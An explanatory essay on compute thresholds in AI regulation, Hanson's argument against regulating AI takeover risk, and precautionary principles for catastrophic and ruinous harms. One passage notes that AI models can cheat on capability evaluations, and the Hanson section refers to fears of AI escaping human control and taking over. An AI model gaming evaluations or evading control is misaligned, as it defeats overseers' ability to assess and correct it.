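Several governments now set similar limits on the training compute of AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a limit a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

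California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use a training compute limit of 10^26 operations. Both states reserve their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When New York amended its law in 2026, it replaced a test based on training costs with this revenue test and kept the compute limit.

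The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold or change the number.

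*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each limit. The table gives the median forecast and 90 percent range for the total released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
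| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

At the end of 2024, Epoch AI's database listed 24 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By April 2025 there were about 30, two of which were above 10^26.

The forecast assumes that total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. Kumar and Manning assigned 30 to 40 percent of that compute to training released models, then divided this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In those years, each tenfold range of model sizes received about ten times as much compute in total as the range below it, so each range held roughly the same number of models.

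About 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest model grows 4.1-fold a year, it moves up by 0.61 of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, so the number of new models above a fixed limit should rise by about nine each year (15 × 0.61). The median forecast is close to this, with 22 new models passing 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total number of models above the limit grows about sevenfold in four years, while computing for AI grows about 280-fold, so a regulator's workload would increase every year but far more slowly than the technology.

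The true totals are probably higher, because the database includes only models that were expensive, popular, highly cited or otherwise notable. Companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties of their own. But the EU does not regulate models that developers release only elsewhere, such as in China.

A limit on training compute also misses capable models that are trained efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model has 37 billion parameters active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's limit. Kumar and Manning estimate that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much.

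Developers and users can make an AI model more capable after its main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, examined techniques such as letting a model use tools or choose the best of several answers. Most of these techniques improved performance on relevant tasks by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning towards its limit, but not the compute used when a user pays for a model to work longer on a problem.

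A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company had put more effort into training a smaller model to reason.

### Repairing the limits

Lawmakers can require officials to revise a limit regularly. California's law, for example, calls for a state department to review its definitions every year. But even frequent revision can fail, as the export controls show. By law, US exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain performance level to tier 3 countries, and any increase in that level had to wait six months. An increase announced in February 2000 took effect on 14 August, and the president announced the next one 16 days later. Frequent revision also gives companies repeated chances to argue for a higher limit.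 The 2002 increase began with a letter from a computer industry coalition, and officials relied on the industry for information about upcoming machines.

A limit tied to the largest existing model would update itself. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers each new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But if the compute used for the largest model grows 4.1-fold a year, a new model that matches today's largest will fall outside the rule in about 20 months, even though it will be just as capable. This matters a great deal if the model could help someone make a weapon against which there is still no defence, though it matters little if defenders have already used newer models to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Regulators also need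 to know how much compute the largest model used, and a developer may keep such a model secret.

Limits on tested capability avoid both problems, since a dangerous skill counts regardless of how much compute produced it or what other models can do. But a test shows only what evaluators got a model to do, and users may later get it to do more. Models can also cheat, and the hardest tests can become too easy, as METR found. Someone may also steal a finished model before evaluators test it. Testing every model would be expensive, so regulators still need a cheap way to choose which to test. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute limits this way, as a first filter followed by closer scrutiny. To keep catching dangerous models as methods improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and so examine more developers.

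### Hanson's objection

In a September 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used this problem to argue against regulating powerful AI. He was answering people who fear that AI will escape human control and take over, and who want strict global rules to prevent it. Many of them propose regulating only the few companies at the frontier, perhaps through a treaty between the United States and China.

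Hanson estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. As costs fall, more countries, companies and other organisations can afford to make, buy or rent a system of a given power. A regime that consistently regulates systems of that power must therefore expand quickly, without obvious limit. Inspectors might start with specialised chips and data centres, but other hardware would soon be powerful enough too. Hanson also sees no clear boundary between AI and other software. Regulatory agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology doesn't change, so he thinks an AI agency could end up controlling most computing.

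He considers regulating only the most powerful systems at any time and relaxing the rules for the rest. This could work if only the most powerful systems might escape control and if they could restrain weaker ones. But if regulation slowed the leaders, others would catch up and come under the rules too, so the number of regulated systems would not stay stable.

Hanson adds that any such regime would amount to a world government, because many countries would soon have to obey it, whereas existing global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge. He also argues that regulation works best when it addresses harms that have already happened in a fairly stable world, and that rules against AI takeover would meet neither condition. He rejects the word "pause" because no breakthrough in controlling AI seems close, so the restrictions could last a long time. They might even delay a breakthrough, since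 people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader objected that countries have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. The reply was that those weapons need far scarcer inputs, which have stayed scarce for decades. Another reader suggested that regulators' tools could improve along with the technology, and that AI still depends on chips and large facilities that governments can monitor. A sceptic answered that if rules stopped leading-edge research, people with gaming computers would overtake today's leading edge within months. That seems too fast, because although hobbyists can benefit from better algorithms, eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated only halves the compute they need.

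In another reply, a commenter argued that slowing down could help even without a breakthrough. The commenter expected nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes, which companies could avoid by applying known safety methods more carefully. Asked whether this would justify regulating everything, the commenter supported regulating products whose designers say there is a significant chance the product will conquer humanity, and perhaps a slightly wider range.

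Hanson is right that the number of organisations to regulate grows as AI gets cheaper, but it need not grow as fast as the cost falls. His estimate concerns the cost of using AI, and a regulator can oversee many paying users through the one company that runs the model. The regulator's task grows much faster once people can download equally capable models or train their own. Kumar and Manning's distribution of model sizes allows a rough estimate for training. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a limit tied to that capability would have to fall by a factor of about 2.8 each year, while the compute used to train the largest models grew about fourfold. Each year's count of new models above the limit would then exceed the previous year's by about 16, instead of nine under a fixed limit. This growth has no obvious end, and the estimate is probably too low because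 the database misses many of the smaller models that a falling limit would cover.

The regime might also not need to hold a given danger constant forever. For instance, restrictions on a hacking capability could end once most organisations had fixed the flaws it exploits. This argument is weaker for a system that escapes human control, because nobody has shown what an adequate defence against it would be.

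One commenter asked why even a dreadful bureaucracy that stifled growth for centuries would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. Hanson accepts in his post that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, and he treats how likely and how severe an AI takeover would be as the main question.

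## What precautionary principles say about the size of the harm

Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify damaging remedies, which leaves open how bad it has to be. Precautionary principles are the best-known attempts to answer this with a rule, but they differ in how much weight they give to the size of the harm. Some apply to any harm. Others apply only above a certain level of harm and treat everything above it alike. A few have a separate rule for ruin.

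### The parts of a precautionary rule

In a 2002 analysis, the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all precautionary principles have three parts. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between an activity and that harm, and a remedy describes what to do. Remedies range from stopping the activity to funding research on alternatives. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on Manson's analysis. In 1999, the philosopher Per Sandin had also listed the force of the rule, meaning whether it requires the remedy or only permits it.

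The size of the harm can affect any of these parts. A rule could exclude small harms, allow action on weaker evidence of large ones, prescribe a stronger remedy as the harm grows, or turn a permission to act into a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a version by the economist Alan Randall that links several parts. If the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the threat each exceed some threshold, the remedy should exceed some level of potency. Randall would also act on weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce information about the threat.

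A regulator who accepts weaker evidence of harm will miss fewer real dangers but restrict more harmless things. Scientists usually guard most carefully against asserting a link that doesn't exist, because a false claim can mislead later research. For a regulator, missing a real link may be worse. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that counting evidence of harm more heavily than evidence of safety would distort people's beliefs in the long run. Defenders of precaution reply that regulators can treat a substance as dangerous without believing that it is. Toxicologists already do something similar when they set an acceptable dose for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100.

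### Three official texts

A United Nations conference produced the Rio Declaration in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998, and the European Commission published its communication on the precautionary principle in February 2000.

| | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread statement | Commission communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Potentially dangerous effects on health or the environment |
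| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Science cannot determine the risk with enough certainty |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, not specified | Measures proportional to the chosen level of protection |
| Force | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone action | Measures should follow | Whether to act is a political decision |

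The Rio principle applies only when the harm would be serious or irreversible. Beyond that threshold, it doesn't require more caution for larger harms, so the same clause covers a poisoned lake and the end of life on earth. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone can comply with the principle without taking any precautions, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

The Wingspread statement sets no minimum size of harm, so it could cover a gardener's weedkiller as well as a new industrial pesticide. It calls for a study of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. But it gives no guidance on when to choose a ban over a mild precaution.

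The Commission came closest to making caution rise with the harm. In its communication, it asks officials to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), the Commission held that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". However, it asks officials to match the measure to their chosen level of protection, and so only indirectly to the harm. A government that wants to be equally safe from a larger harm will need a stricter measure, but the Commission doesn't specify how safe it should be.

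### A technology whose worst case grows

Suppose a company engineers a soil microbe that supplies crops with nitrogen, so farmers need less fertiliser. Each new version survives longer and spreads further. The worst case is that the microbe damages the crops.

| Version | Spread | Worst case | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Dies in the treated field after one season | One farm loses a harvest | $10 million |
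| Regional | Survives winter and spreads between farms | A region loses several harvests | $1 billion |
| Global | Spreads between continents, and nobody can recall it | Staple crops fail everywhere for good | $20 billion |

Insurers can estimate the field and regional risks from past crop diseases. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst case for the global version, though biologists can describe how it might happen. The Rio principle would not cover the field version and would treat the regional and global versions alike. The Wingspread statement would cover all three in the same words.

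### Maximin and Gardiner's core principle

Several philosophers have expressed precaution as the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so people can apply it when they have none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two options whose outcomes have the following values.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
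|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects option A, because its worst outcome is 6 and option B's is 5. If scenario 1 has a 99 percent chance of occurring, option A is worth 6.99 on average and option B is worth 14.9. Someone who always followed maximin would therefore give up large gains to avoid trivial losses.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he based on the work of John Rawls:

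1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threat is realistic.

The field microbe does not meet these conditions, because one lost harvest is bearable. The regional microbe does not meet them either, because insurers can estimate its risk. The global microbe's worst case is unacceptable and its probability cannot be reliably estimated, so Gardiner's principle forbids it if people can live acceptably well with ordinary fertiliser. If millions are going hungry without the microbe, they care a great deal about the gains, and the principle no longer applies. Gardiner's principle therefore depends on both how bad the catastrophe would be and how bad life would be with the precaution.

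Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Many rules that usually give different advice would all recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so the core case gives little guidance about harder ones. Gardiner considers climate change a core case for his principle, and thinks that people who disagree about taking precautions there disagree about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges his claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution. It describes precautionary practices in navigation that nobody can rank from weak to strong. If that is right, "more caution" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which practice should change.

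*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. People may decide pessimistically because they lack sharp probabilities, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. Better science would remove only the first reason.

A cautious person could also follow the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compared the two rules using the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save. He valued the lake's death at −12 and the harm that iron would do to land animals at −5.

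| | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, and minimax regret favours adding iron. Hansson chooses maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

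### Steel's proportionality

Steel requires only that scientific uncertainty not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, and that the precaution be proportional to the threat. He does not fix the harm, the evidence or the remedy in advance. He counts a precaution as proportional if it is consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also count against it, and efficient if no other consistent precaution would achieve the same aim at a lower cost.

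Suppose a government wants to prevent the permanent loss of any staple crop. It might begin by forbidding any action that could possibly cause such a loss. This rule would forbid the global microbe, but it would also forbid banning the microbe, because continued reliance on fertiliser might, for all anyone knows, lead to a permanent loss too. The government should therefore require slightly more evidence, such as a scientifically plausible mechanism. If the microbe meets that standard and the ban does not, the rule is consistent. To be efficient, the government should then choose the cheapest remedy that works. If engineers can make the microbe dependent on a nutrient that farmers supply, the government should require this instead of a ban.

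Steel's tests also limit what people can justify in the name of precaution. He argues that if no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify it. But the results depend heavily on which safety target somebody chooses. A government that only wanted to avoid worldwide famine might accept a microbe that a government with a stricter target would reject.

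### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of precautionary principles, but he defended one for catastrophes. He called it the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and later the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. It applies when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Under the principle, regulators should accept weaker evidence and add a large margin of safety, but they should still choose the least costly means and consider whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

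Sunstein would leave the field and regional microbes to ordinary cost–benefit analysis. For the global microbe, he would want a margin of safety, such as the nutrient dependence together with years of trials on an isolated island. Unlike Gardiner, he does not require people to be nearly indifferent to the benefits, so his principle still applies if the microbe would feed the hungry. However, he gives no formula for the size of the margin, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

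### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that ruin calls for a different rule from ordinary harm. A gambler can win back a partial loss but has to leave the game once he loses everything. They call ruin an absorbing barrier because nothing that reaches it can return.

One part of their argument concerns repeated risks. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n independent exposures is

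1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is 9.5 percent after 1,000 exposures, 63 percent after 10,000 and over 99 percent after 50,000. A regulator who approves every exposure because each one's risk is tiny will therefore eventually make ruin almost certain. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

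They also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite, because the loss lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Cost–benefit analysis then stops working, and anyone proposing an activity must show with near certainty that it is safe.

The rule applies only where harm can spread through a whole system and a single event can dominate the total harm. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident does local damage and scientists have studied the risks extensively. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, because these can spread uncontrollably and a few varieties cover vast areas. They would therefore ban the global microbe however large its benefits, but subject the regional one to careful risk management as long as barriers kept it regional.

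On their account, caution should increase with scale even when the possible harm falls short of ruin, because harm usually grows faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. A small amount of pollution may therefore need no special rule, even when a large amount of the same substance does.

Ruin is not inevitable if the risk keeps falling. If the chance is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance over all future years is below 2 percent. The argument still applies to a regulator who approves one small risk after another without adding them up, but it does not show that every genuine risk of ruin will eventually lead to ruin.

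If ruin has an infinite cost, a one-in-two chance of it and a one-in-a-billion chance also have the same infinite expected cost, so the calculation cannot show that reducing one to the other is worthwhile. Nor does it help in choosing between options that all carry some chance of ruin. Manson made a similar objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe calls for a remedy. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for that reason, and a precaution might likewise lead to catastrophe.

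Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero. They argue that nature has produced trillions of variations over three billion years without ending life, so its usual variations are safe. They prefer removing a danger to adding a new intervention, which may have side effects. This reasoning helps when the alternative to a technology has a long record. It helps less with the microbe, because the alternative is industrial fertiliser, which people have also used worldwide, but for only about a century.

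According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that it covers only realistic possibilities. Genetically modified crops show how hard it is to decide what is realistic. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues had already argued that past survival doesn't prove safety, any more than surviving a round of Russian roulette does. But they count nature's long survival as evidence of safety, so the dispute is partly about how much experience is enough.

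### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein mainly objects to what he calls the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some such risk, so the principle forbids all of them. Weaker versions avoid this problem, but Sunstein considers them trivial because everyone agrees that people can take precautions without absolute proof.

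Randall replies that most precautionary principles require a serious threat, and that acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous. Many authors also exclude very unlikely risks. Steel thinks this is not enough, because a precaution might have harmful effects likely enough to pass the same test. Sandin suggested judging a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics against infection. Steel objects that it would be unreasonable to ignore the resistant bacteria that antibiotics can produce.

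Steel's consistency test answers Sunstein's objection better, because it applies the same standard of evidence to the threat and to the remedy. The objection holds against a literal reading of the Wingspread statement, where any harm is enough to call for precaution, but not against rules that compare the dangers of the threat and the remedy, including Sunstein's own principle for catastrophes.

The Rio principle, one of the weaker versions, still rules out opposing regulation just because nobody has conclusively proved a link to harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many historical cases in which people made that argument even though some evidence of a link existed. The principle does not determine what a government should do instead.

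### Peterson's incoherence result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precautionary rules for choosing between actions conflict with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, gives the premises in plain words. "Fatal" here means bad enough to trigger precaution:

- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. The chances must not be negligible.
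- Trade-off: if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some decrease in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- Ordering: a person can rank all the acts without contradiction.

The trade-off premise implies that two acts can be equally good even though one is less likely to be fatal, because that act's other outcomes are slightly worse. But if the difference in likelihood is large enough, the precaution premise implies that the less dangerous act is better, so the two premises contradict each other. Peterson concluded that precaution should guide what people believe, or how they make decisions, but should not determine which act they choose.

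Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but rejects three of its assumptions. The proof requires people to know all the possible outcomes, but precaution often matters most when they do not. Few people foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The precaution premise also counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it could favour an act with five separate fatal outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance, over an act with a single equally bad outcome at 10 percent.

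He also rejects the trade-off premise, because calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it. This is plausible for human extinction, but Peterson's definition also allows outcomes such as a thousand deaths a year, and societies accept more deaths than that in return for road travel. Peterson's result is therefore a serious problem for a precautionary rule about ordinary large harms, but a much less serious one for a rule about ruin.

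### Resilience, and the freedom to innovate

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harm. Resilience means being able to cope with harms nobody predicted, learn from them and recover. He thought anticipation worked well when people understood the dangers, but wasted resources on the wrong ones when they didn't. Wealth and knowledge help people survive most kinds of trouble, so precautions that slow the growth of either can make society less safe.

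Wildavsky particularly opposed requiring people to prove something safe before they try it, because they learn what is safe by trying things. Taleb and colleagues agree with him about local risks. They describe progress as a series of small experiments whose failures people learn from, and they object only to experiments that could bring down the whole system. Nobody recovers or learns from ruin, so resilience cannot help once it has happened.

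Backups can keep a disaster from becoming ruin. If the world stored seeds in sealed vaults and grew food in closed greenhouses, the global microbe's worst case might be a famine followed by recovery, which would be dreadful but not an absorbing barrier. A government unsure whether to ban a technology could fund such backups, which would also protect it from dangers it had not thought of.

In the mid-2000s, the futurist Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a direct rival to the precautionary principle. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They must rely on science instead of popular fears, and count the opportunities a restriction would destroy as well as its direct costs. He also wants restrictions to be proportionate to the probability and magnitude of the effects, so he accepts that caution should rise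 with the harm.

More and the Wingspread group therefore disagree most about cases in which neither side can prove anything, where his rule lets the innovator proceed and theirs does not. Companies usually know the most about their own products, which is a reason to make them provide the evidence. But future customers cannot testify to the value of a product they have never seen, which is a reason to give innovators some benefit of the doubt. More's default does little harm if it is wrong about the field microbe, but a single mistake about the global one could be irreversible.

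### Evidence on both kinds of error

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of cases, such as asbestos, in which governments had acted too late. Readers could object that it left out false alarms. The second volume, in 2013, included a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who had examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described that way.

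Hansen and Tickner found that only four of 88 claimed false alarms were genuine. In 1970 a fungus damaged the US corn crop, and officials took precautions against a second outbreak that never came. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur. The other two were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food. In the other 84 cases, they judged that the risk was real, that scientists had not settled the question, that no government had regulated, or that critics had confused a false alarm with something else, such as a remedy that created a different risk.

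This shows that critics' examples were often poor, but not that false alarms are rare, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of precautions. An unsettled case may later turn out to be a false alarm, and a remedy that creates a worse risk is a mistake even if the original danger was real. Critics can also list only the restrictions they know about, and nobody can name a medicine that a company abandoned early. The genuine false alarms also did harm. The swine flu vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

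Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 provides a more direct estimate of the harm a precaution can cause. The country shut down its nuclear power stations and replaced them mainly with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by up to 38 percent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

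They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population. For comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The evacuation was also a protective measure, so both figures mostly count deaths caused by the response rather than by radiation.

The study does not show that the whole shutdown was a mistake, because it estimates the deaths from higher prices but not the chance that another reactor would have failed. Some reactors also needed inspection after the earthquake, and subsidised heating might have prevented many of the deaths while the reactors stayed closed. Still, a government that considered only the danger of reactors would have missed a harm of this size. The ruin argument would not have supported the shutdown, since Taleb and colleagues leave local nuclear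 risks to cost–benefit analysis.

### Whether international law requires precaution about AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and enough leading experts are worried about AI to meet the Rio threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They add that the right to life in human rights treaties obliges states to act. The human rights argument has a practical advantage because international courts can already hear such claims.

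The strongest legal support for precautionary principles comes from rulings that link precaution to due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take appropriate measures when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2024 the tribunal applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the precautionary principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess industrial risks properly and inform the public.

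None of these rulings concerned AI, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge opposing authorities. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty it was interpreting.

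The weaker claim that international law allows states to take precautions is easier to defend. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted dangerous AI systems could use this reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, even if most experts thought the danger remote.

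The legal scholar John McGinnis opposes such restrictions for now. He argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that if a catastrophe is irreversible, proof may come too late. That is a good reason not to wait for proof, but it doesn't settle which measures to take. The Rio principle refers to cost-effective measures, and due diligence requires reasonable care, which a state might satisfy by testing AI systems and sharing information about their dangers with other states. Druzin and colleagues go further and would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms, a standard that few existing technologies could have met.

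## Small probabilities of very large harms

Precautionary principles rarely give a number for how much caution should rise as a possible harm grows. A calculation of expected harm does. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected harm of one death. If a regulator wants to keep expected harm below a limit L, the highest tolerable probability of a harm of size H is

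p = L / H

If a regulator sets a fixed limit on expected deaths, the probability of the worst accident that it can tolerate halves each time that accident's death toll doubles. Suppose the limit is one expected death and the worst accident would kill 1,000 people, so the regulator can tolerate a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the death toll doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as large after two years, and the tolerable probability will have fallen to 1 in 64,000.

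This calculation leaves out benefits. Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it goes well and a harm H if it goes badly. A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome, will go ahead if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means that

p < B / (B + H)

If the benefit is $1 million and the harm is $999 million, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. If both grow 64-fold, the limit stays the same because the ratio between them hasn't changed. Caution that rises with the stakes therefore needs a further reason. The harm might grow faster than the benefit, or it might become large enough to cause ruin and end all later gains. Extra gains might also be worth less to people who already have a lot.

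To see how declining value works, suppose a society has an income of 100 and its welfare is the logarithm of its income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. A project will either raise income by some amount or lower it by the same amount. The table gives the highest probability of loss the society should accept.

| Amount at stake | If risk-neutral | If welfare is logarithmic |
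|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49.8% |
| 8 | 50% | 48.0% |
| 64 | 50% | 32.6% |
| 99 | 50% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% |

The stakes grow eightfold between the first two rows, but caution hardly rises. It rises steeply once the society could lose most of what it has. In the last row the society would lose everything, and no gain could make up for that because the logarithm of income falls without limit as income approaches zero. The declining value of additional income is therefore a strong reason for extra caution about a global catastrophe, but a weak one for extra caution about a large harm that affects only a small part of the economy.

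### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A limit of 1 in 64,000 is useful only if someone can tell whether a technology meets it. Scientists sometimes calculate far smaller probabilities, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not take them at face value. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

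P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader should put the risk about a thousand times higher than the report does.

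A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives depend on the answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, producing fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

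Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the earth. One fear was that a collider would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York put this risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

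The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the earth, the moon or visible stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in this argument. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed earth, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger.

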